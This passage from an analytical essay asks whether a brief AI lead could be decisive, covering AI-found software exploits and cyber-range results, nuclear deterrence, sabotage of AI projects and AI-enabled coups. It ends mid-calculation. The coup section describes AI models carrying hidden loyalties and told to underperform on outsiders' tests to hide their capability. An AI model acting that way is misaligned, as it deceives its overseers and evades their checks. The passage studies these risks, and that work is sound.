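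Attacks can also multiply while a flaw remains open. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this and finds that defenders keep control only if their rates of discovering and patching flaws both exceed the growth rate of attacker activity. In a simplified version, if attacks grow at a rate g and defenders discover flaws at a rate d, attacks multiply on average by d/(d − g) before discovery. With d at 0.2 a day, this factor is 2 when g is 0.1 a day and 20 when g is 0.19. Once g reaches d, the average is infinite, because a few flaws stay hidden long enough for attacks to multiply enormously.

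If AI doubles both rates, the factor stays the same. Problems arise when AI speeds up some steps and not others. In the paper's numerical example, AI makes patching faster but leaves discovery as the bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unlimited.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest real case of a lead in hacking began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had developed many exploits for them without human guidance. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another for 16 years in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

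Google, Microsoft and the other launch partners used the model to search their own software for flaws, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. By June 2, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

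On June 9, Anthropic made a similar model generally available, 63 days after the announcement. A 63-day head start for defenders would just cover the 60-day delay in installing fixes in the example above. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, but organisations outside the project could do little until their suppliers sent them fixes.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, which mostly measures how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its nearest rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was about three months ahead of the trend, so the gap between the two models was roughly four months. Some sceptics saw no gap because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier internal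 version of Mythos Preview.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. However, spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages here were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

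Anthropic's clearest lead was in exploiting flaws, which matters more for attack because defenders can often fix flaws without exploiting them.

Other developers caught up with Mythos Preview within months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5 both nearly completed a simulated 32-step network attack. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it got full marks on one of the tests that had set Mythos Preview apart. OpenAI probably caught up within about five months, since GPT-5.6 Sol came out before GPT-6 Astra.

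### What a hostile holder could have done

The episode shows that one company can briefly hold the means to break into software that almost everyone uses. Anthropic used its lead to get flaws fixed, but a group that wanted power could have kept them secret, and outsiders might not have known that the model existed.

A secret collection of software flaws loses its value once others have similar models. Suppose a group knows of 1,000 secret flaws when its rivals catch up, and defenders find and fix half of the remaining ones each month. After six months, about 16 are left. Using a flaw may reveal it, so the group would do best to strike once, early and at many targets. But fixing a flaw does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so an attack made during a short lead can still do damage after the lead has ended.

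The episode is much weaker evidence that such a group would have succeeded, because nobody used Mythos Preview against a government that was trying to stop it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, judged the model a step up on earlier ones. But the institute could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported on the news site Digit.

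### AISI's simulated networks

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. On another range, it succeeded in three attempts out of ten, while every other model had failed every time. If it could retry unnoticed, five independent attempts would give it an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

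The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

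Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The model might have done worse against people or software looking for intruders.

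These results are the best evidence that a small gap in quality can matter a great deal. One company's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within months. Government defenders with only GPT-5.6 Sol could not rely on it to find the routes that GPT-6 Astra would use. With GPT-6 Astra, they could test their own network first, at a price almost any organisation could afford, and close the routes it found.

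RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to tests of AI's offensive cyber abilities, because models may soon pass every test without defenders. RAND's researchers also saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. An organisation that only partly cleans up after a failed attack may therefore make the next one easier.

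### When AI defends the network

A few experiments have given both sides AI. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a competition in which AI agents attacked and defended machines. The defenders patched successfully 54.3 per cent of the time, while the attackers gained initial access 28.3 per cent of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared when they also had to keep their services running. Real organisations nearly always have to do this, so the second result is more relevant.

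*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) used teams with one attacking and one defending agent for each machine. Models succeeded at only 20 to 40 per cent of the challenges and did worse at defence than at attack. Both studies are from October 2025 and used models much weaker than those available now.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested newer models on networks of up to 30 machines. Attackers had success rates of 41 to 100 per cent on undefended networks, but 0 to 55 per cent when AI agents defended them. On a simulated military network, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. On a simulated company network, it tripled the time the attacker took and cut the number of captured machines by 45 per cent, but did not stop the attack.

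Researchers also tried a smaller model that runs on an organisation's own computers. It defended the military network as well as Opus 4.6 did. On the company network it detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, ten times faster than Opus 4.6.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Opus 4.6 always attacked, imitating five known hacking groups, and either Opus 4.6 or the smaller model defended. Each combination of hacking group and defender competed once on a company network and once on a military one, for 20 contests. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and each contest lasted about six hours in total.

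| Defender's model | Company network | Military network |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, the same as the attacker's | attacker won 5 of 5 | attacker won 0 of 5 |
| the smaller model | attacker won 5 of 5 | attacker won 0 of 5 |

The attackers captured between 2 and 12 machines in each contest on the company network, but lost or reached a stalemate in every contest on the military network. Who won depended on the network, even when the defender had a weaker model than the attacker. The military network was also harder to break into when undefended. In earlier work, an AI attacker needed about 48 hours to capture all of it, compared with 4 hours for the company network.

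The experiment covered only two networks, so it cannot show which features protected the military one. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies the smaller model and benefits from favourable results for it. Opus 4.6 is older than Mythos Preview, and a stronger attacker might have broken into the military network whichever model defended it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Evidence from real attacks came slowly. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. That month, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when its agent fails, while a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server stops its own organisation's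 work.

By November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC advised in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

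The attackers didn't need the best models because their targets were so poorly protected. The Decoder reports that AISI found a long run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attacker could therefore make about 71 runs with the cheaper model for the price of one with the stronger model, which may be more useful if thousands of organisations have left old flaws open.

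Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

Fast patching has become harder because so many new flaws are being discovered. The Record reported that the NCSC had warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which they would have to install many urgent updates at once. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

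Every fix changes working software and may break something. If an organisation installs 1,000 fixes a month, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping an important system, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such failure each month. It can test each fix for two weeks before installing it, but that leaves the flaw open to attack for longer. A hospital or an air traffic control service might reasonably fear a failed update more than an attack.

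KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet. Flaws in disconnected systems are harder for attackers to reach, which eases the choice between patching quickly and testing patches first.

### Slow defenders or better attackers

For most organisations, slow adoption matters more than the gap between models. Suppose an attacker's model is five weeks ahead, which is about how far Google seemed to be behind its main rivals in October. With the times used earlier, an organisation that takes 120 days to install fixes is exposed for 160 days, only 35 of them because of the attacker's lead. An organisation that installs fixes in two days is exposed for 42 days, most of them because of that lead.

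Conspirators would need to get into particular networks, such as those of the army, the police and the main ministries, and perhaps the systems that control automated weapons, so they could not simply pick the organisation with the worst security. If those networks were well run, the conspirators would need flaws that nobody else had found, and a lead of a few months could help them a great deal until others caught up. They would not need a lead if the networks were as neglected as those that criminals broke into in autumn 2026, because they could use a cheap open model.

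Defenders also need access to the best models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that high prices or another country's export decisions could cut a country's defenders off from the best AI while its adversaries still have it, and that access through a supplier can be revoked. Conspirators inside an AI company could likewise cut off their own government at the moment they attacked. If the government had no other supplier and fell back on open-weight models, its defenders would be about seven months behind, going by the gap on The Last Ones. Fixes already installed would still work, but the defenders would be slower to find new flaws and notice intruders.

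## War and nuclear deterrence between states with comparable AI

Breaking into an enemy's networks does not defeat its army, and trying to conquer an enemy with nuclear weapons may be suicidal. Weisiger argues that even the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would gain less from it in war than many expect. Weisiger compares a country that has AGI with one that has an advanced military but no AGI. That gap is much larger than a few months' lead over a rival with similar models, so these obstacles should be at least as serious between near-equals.

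### Five obstacles to an easy victory

Armies try to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads, and the defender can guard only one properly. The defender stops 90 per cent of attacks on the guarded road and 20 per cent on the other. If the attacker flips a coin to choose, the defender stops 55 per cent of attacks on average, however good its AI is at predicting human plans.

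Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had sent troops to the Ardennes sooner, they could have encircled the German army. AI might have identified the best gamble, but it would not have removed the risk. Near-human-level AI may also have blind spots that an enemy can exploit. A superhuman system could not predict a coin flip either, but it might make the flip matter less. If it detected attacks early enough for the defender to stop 80 per cent of those on the unguarded road, the defender would stop 85 per cent overall.

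Weisiger also argues that better reasoning cannot spare an attacker from having to fight through a well-prepared defence. Modern firepower destroys troops that gather in one place, so defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground slowly while the attacker takes losses. AI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but they would still be heavy. James Fearon, another political scientist, expects AI to favour defenders in conventional war, because it improves targeting and attackers have to expose themselves to take ground. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection.

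A modest technological lead can still win a limited war. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, whose defenders had no nuclear weapons. A lead in superhuman AI could go further by producing weapons that nobody had prepared to defend against.

Any successful weapon gives the enemy a reason to develop a way to counter it. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Suppose the leader introduces a new weapon every 12 months and its rival needs six months to counter each one. For half of each year, the leader has a weapon the rival cannot yet counter. If the leader introduces one every three months and the rival still needs six, the leader always has two such weapons. Similar AI makes the second case unlikely because it also speeds up the rival's countermeasures, but a superhuman lead could make that case normal.

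Few weapons survive long in a war between well-armed opponents, so production limits how hard an army can fight. If a country builds 1,000 drones a day and loses 10 per cent of its fleet daily, the fleet settles at 10,000. Better AI that cuts the losses to 8 per cent raises this to 12,500, but a rival with the older AI can match it by building 1,250 drones a day. Under Lanchester's law, numbers can matter even more than quality. A superhuman AI might design far better factories, but production would remain a limit until its owner built them.

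Finally, winning battles does not guarantee political control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda could persuade people to act against their core interests, and thinks suspicion of it might harden their resistance. Near-human-level AI would probably leave an occupier dependent on local police and officials. This is the weakest of the five obstacles to a country with a lead in superhuman AI, since an occupier that could automate surveillance and policing would need much less local cooperation. It also matters little to a country that only wants to destroy its rival's AI industry and then withdraw.

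### Second strike and how to defeat it

A state has a second strike if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Fearon points out that North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its enemies, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions rather than wrestling matches, because the weaker side can win if it is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war. Even vast wealth from AI would not change this as long as the weaker side kept its second strike.

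Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could defeat a second strike by destroying its rival's whole arsenal, disabling the systems that command it, or intercepting the missiles after launch.

Destroying a country's nuclear arsenal requires finding all of it. If the country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each, its chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. At 99 per cent each, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Russia and China also have road-mobile missile launchers, which add many more targets.

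| Chance of finding each target | 3 submarines | 10 submarines | 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.001% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The table assumes that the attacker's chances of finding each target are independent. If a new kind of sensor works either on every submarine or on none, the chance of finding all ten could be as high as the chance of finding one. A sudden breakthrough is therefore more dangerous than the table suggests, but a single countermeasure could hide the whole fleet again.

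Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and their engines are so quiet that nuclear submarines have collided underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. The defender could respond with jamming or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Mobile launchers can be even simpler to hide, because netting over roads and dummy vehicles make the search harder and don't require advanced AI.

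Disabling an enemy's command systems may delay retaliation without preventing it. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help disable command systems. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery and retaliation.

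Missiles are hard to intercept because they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys along with their warheads. If one surviving submarine launched 200 warheads and the defence stopped each with 99 per cent probability, the chance of stopping them all would be only 13 per cent. A country facing a near-perfect missile defence could also deliver bombs by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy country in advance.

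### How large a lead would break deterrence

Fearon argues that deterrence would survive even if one side had superintelligence. A disarming attack requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Better AI could improve simulations, but it would be hard to tell whether they were accurate. Fearon would change his view if AI could control people's minds, which he considers fanciful. He accepts that AI might weaken existing nuclear forces, and that states would then have to spend heavily to make them secure again.

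Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure about superintelligence. They expect rivals to adapt if progress is gradual, but think that an advance from below human level to far above it in weeks or months could create dangerous periods. Rivals might not notice some of these, because a country could suddenly become much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects without building anything that others could see.

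There is disagreement about how much damage an attacker would accept. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, and the attacker destroys 90 per cent of them and intercepts 90 per cent of the rest, so that six get through. In the classic view of deterrence, six are enough to make the attack senseless. But American policy has long treated reducing losses from 20 cities to two as worthwhile. An authoritarian ruler who cared less about civilians might accept losses that would deter a democracy, and so could attack with a smaller technical lead.

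Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence might fail because a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence has to spend ten times as much. AI could reverse this by making one side's weapons much cheaper to design and build. In Pimpale's example, the leader's interceptors fall to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million.

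This example assumes a hundredfold fall in cost, though the article forecasts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. It also assumes the follower gets no savings. The table compares other possibilities, starting from Pimpale's prices.

| Fall in the leader's costs | Fall in the follower's costs | Leader's interceptor | Follower's missile | Leader's spending per $1 of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
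| none | none | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| tenfold | tenfold | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 |
| tenfold | eightfold | $1 million | $125,000 | $8 |
| tenfold | none | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| hundredfold | none | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |

If both sides have similar AI, missile defence remains a losing strategy for the leader unless the leader's costs fall more than ten times as far as the follower's.

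Even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. Pimpale examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, and found that the direct costs of what they sold made up 31 to 51 per cent of spending. If AI eliminated all their research and administrative costs but left the direct costs unchanged, total spending would fall by a factor of only two or three. However, Pimpale argues that components would become cheaper too. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

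Besides interceptors, Pimpale's plan includes radar satellites that might detect submarines by their wakes and underwater drones that could then follow them. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order an attack. In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible. Most mobile launchers would then be in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines would be at sea, so the attacker's search would be closer to the case in the first column of the submarine table than to the one in the last.

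In Pimpale's scenario, the leading state does not need superintelligence. Its AI can do almost all low-expertise office work and most programming, and works faster than people. But he estimates that turning a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm a rival would take two to five years. He puts America's current lead over China at about seven months. If that lead stayed the same, China would have AI as good as America's starting systems seven months into the effort, and could use it to design countermeasures for at least 17 months before America finished.

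The two sides of the debate therefore have different gaps in mind.

| Source | Gap between the rivals | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Weisiger | one has AGI, the other an advanced military without it | real but limited gains in conventional war; deterrence survives |
| Fearon | anything up to one side alone having superintelligence | deterrence survives |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | gradual progress that leaves time to respond | deterrence probably survives |
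| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | a jump to superhuman AI within weeks or months | deterrence might fail |
| Pimpale | a large lead, not necessarily superhuman, and years to use it | deterrence might fail |

None of them argues that a few months' lead over a rival with similar AI would be enough. But if Pimpale is right, a lead could be decisive even without superhuman AI, provided the follower was far behind.

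Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the value of a slight lead in AI. When the first superintelligence exists, the leader may have only such a lead, because its closest rivals will probably have AI much better than today's. They explain that this case is easy to confuse with one in which very advanced AI faces a country that has only today's AI. Very advanced AI might well defeat such a country, and people often picture the first superintelligence facing an opponent like that.

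A rival's AI industry matters as much as its nuclear arsenal. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time. China could use that time to improve its AI and make its weapons harder to find, so the author doubts that the United States could disarm it. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, which could leave it more vulnerable in the long run. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure economically.

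Deterrence also has limits. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own destruction over Ukraine. A country ahead in AI might win more wars of this kind, in places its nuclear-armed rivals cared about but would not fight a nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a United States that lost the race would lose much of its influence abroad but could still defend its own territory.

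### What the American nuclear monopoly bought

The United States had the only atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. This four-year lead in an entirely new kind of weapon was much larger than a few months' lead between similar AI models.

The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, which was already losing. It gave the United States much less leverage over the Soviet Union, which tightened its control of eastern Europe and in 1948 blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air and did not use nuclear weapons to end the blockade. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet nuclear programme. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

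Winter-Levy attributes American restraint during its nuclear monopoly partly to politics. Leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a different government could have achieved with the same monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. A less scrupulous government might have tried them, though the United States had few bombs at first.

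American nuclear superiority outlasted the monopoly. According to Pimpale, the United States was briefly able to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and some Americans thought it was close to being able to do so again in the 1980s. A secret 1983 study found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy had also become good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the Atlantic. Despite its lead, the United States never tried such an attack, which would have risked American cities on an untested operation.

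A temporary lead is worth more if its holder is willing to use it at once. The United States built more bombs during its four-year nuclear monopoly, but the Soviet Union used that time to develop its own. A state with an AI lead of a few months would have less time to produce weapons, persuade its own officials to use them, and defeat an enemy that was also improving.

### When a false belief is enough to start a war

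A lead does not have to be decisive to be dangerous, because rivals act on what they believe about it. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability q that a rival's AI project will lead to its own subjugation, which would cost it L. Attacking the project would cost C and stop it with probability s. The attack looks worthwhile if

s × q × L > C

If L is 100, C is 20 and s is 0.5, the government attacks when it believes q is above 40 per cent. If it believes q is 50 per cent when the true figure is 2 per cent, it accepts a loss of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

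In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect rivals to sabotage it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a model's training and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this response, each should be deterred from trying. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, and recommend clear warnings, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

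States have attacked dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The paper adds that mutual sabotage can be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it.

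*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that planes and missiles are easy to count, whereas tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading. Two rival governments could each conclude that they were ahead and might go to war expecting to win. A government might also mistake a rival's ordinary lead of a few months for the start of an intelligence explosion and sabotage a project that posed little danger.

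Successful sabotage can shorten or end a lead, which is another reason to doubt that a modest lead would last long enough to be decisive. But the victim may retaliate. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence, considers how to discourage such attacks. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not work, because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept the loss of its own weaker projects if the leader lost its projects too. Threatening harsher retaliation is more frightening but less believable, especially if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

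There is some evidence that beliefs about the size of a lead affect these decisions. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the American government on a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Their views on the advantage of being first influenced how seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. Participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of a real attack, so their advice may overstate what governments would do.

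Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy it, in which case an attack would destroy what China hoped to steal.

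RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative to threats of sabotage in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops AGI first.

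In the example above, a more resilient industry lowers the attacker's chance of success. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a government that puts q at 50 per cent expects to save only 15 by attacking, which is less than the cost of 20. Better defences reduce what a country would lose if its rival got ahead. If L falls from 100 to 60 and s stays at 0.5, the expected saving is again 15. Both measures make an attack less attractive, even to a government that overestimates its rival's lead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends restraint, reassurance and resilience rather than threats of preventive war.

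Fear of a disarming strike could cause a nuclear war even if such a strike were impossible. Rendall and colleagues warn that this fear might make governments quicker to launch in a crisis. Governments could also try to protect their ability to retaliate in ways that make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib expect that some would let more people order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop them. A fault in such a system could start a nuclear war.

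## Taking over a country whose courts, legislature and army also have AI

Nuclear weapons can deter a foreign government, but they don't stop a president or a company from seizing power at home. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied that danger in *AI-enabled coups*. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for taking power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and they describe three conditions that would make a coup easier: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

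AI systems with a singular loyalty openly obey one leader. Human soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order or carry it out slowly. Davidson says in Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson* that a gun does not refuse to fire, and that leaders may come to expect the same of AI.

AI systems with a secret loyalty appear to serve an army or ministry but follow hidden instructions from someone else, most likely the head of the company that made them. That person could order the company's internal AI to build the same loyalty into each new generation of models, until some of these models controlled weapons.

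Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that an executive or a senior official could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, and hide how capable it was by telling it to do badly on outsiders' tests.

They concede that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because "different actors could keep each other in check". But they think a serious risk remains even if several companies have similar AI. The two claims are compatible because several companies can have equally good models while courts and opposition parties have worse ones or none. A plotter can also exploit singular and secret loyalty without having the best model, since both depend on whom an AI obeys.

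### Which routes to power need a better model

The table sorts the routes that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe by how much each depends on having better AI than everyone else.

| Route | Who could take it | What else it requires | Lead in AI required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering loyal military AI to seize power | head of state or senior commander | authority over an army that has replaced many soldiers with machines | none |
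| Removing legal checks one by one | head of state | a loyal party, and AI that does officials' work | none, though exclusive access would help |
| Misleading officers through an AI adviser | whoever controls or can hack the adviser | officers who rely on the same system | none for its controller, some for a hacker |
| Using secret loyalties in military AI | head of an AI company | tampering that nobody finds | a lead over the auditors |
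| Hacking an automated army | company executives, officials or officers | flaws in many systems at once | large |
| Building an army in secret | company executives or officials | automated factories that nobody stops | very large |

If an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, the president could make the reasonable-sounding demand that they obey the commander-in-chief. If the robots are then programmed to follow both the law and the president, without clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict, the president could later give an illegal order and expect many of them to carry it out.

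Opponents with equally good AI could not install it in those robots. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson makes the same point about government departments. An opponent's AI can analyse a decision and recommend another, but it has no legal authority to act. The military route would require an army far more automated than any today, but not superhuman AI, because the robots would need to be only about as good as the soldiers they replaced.

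A president can also remove legal checks without robots, which political scientists call an executive coup when it goes far enough. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that had become authoritarian by 2020. Governments often have powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and AI could make up for that shortage. Suppose each investigation takes 100 hours. An agency with 500 investigators who each work 1,800 hours a year can then investigate 9,000 people a year. If AI does 90 of the 100 hours, the same staff can investigate 90,000, which might be enough to reach local activists as well as party leaders.

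The activists could use the same AI to prepare their defence and to show that the agency was singling them out. But they could not open investigations of their own, and they would still need a court to stop the agency.

The head of a company faces more obstacles. A secret loyalty has to survive every test outsiders run, including tests nobody has invented yet. Davidson points out that somebody could examine a stored copy of the model five years later and expose the plot. If the chance of exposure were 20 per cent a year, the secret would have a 33 per cent chance of lasting five years. An army would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems. The company's general-purpose model would have to pass its loyalty on to enough of them while contractors and other companies' AI checked the designs. Auditors with equally good AI would make this harder, although they might still fail if the company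 withheld its training data.

Hacking an army's AI is harder than the attacks on simulated networks described earlier, because the attacker has to take over or disable many systems at once and keep control while the army responds. It would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of those systems and put the same flaws in them. Building a secret army would require the largest lead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine one project doing more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, then making the weapons without human workers who could report it. A project whose rivals had similar AI could not do this.

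Even exclusive access might not be enough by itself. Davidson thinks it is much less clear that a head of state could stage a coup using only better strategic advice, and expects the advice to be most useful for getting loyal AI into the army and the government. He also expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at programming. Developers can train a model on whether its programs pass tests, but the results of a political plan take years to appear and have many causes. Plotters whose model is six months ahead at programming may therefore get no better political advice than their opponents.

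Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He did not estimate how much of that risk would remain if rivals had similar AI.

### Why a few battalions can be enough

Plotters do not have to defeat the whole army if most of it stays in barracks. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. To make a coup look as if it has already succeeded, plotters seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. Some call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

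A simple calculation shows why this can work even if every officer dislikes the coup. Suppose an officer values stopping the coup at 1, but would lose 4 by resisting and ending up on the losing side. Staying out costs nothing. If q is the chance that enough other units will resist, resisting is worthwhile when

q − 4(1 − q) > 0

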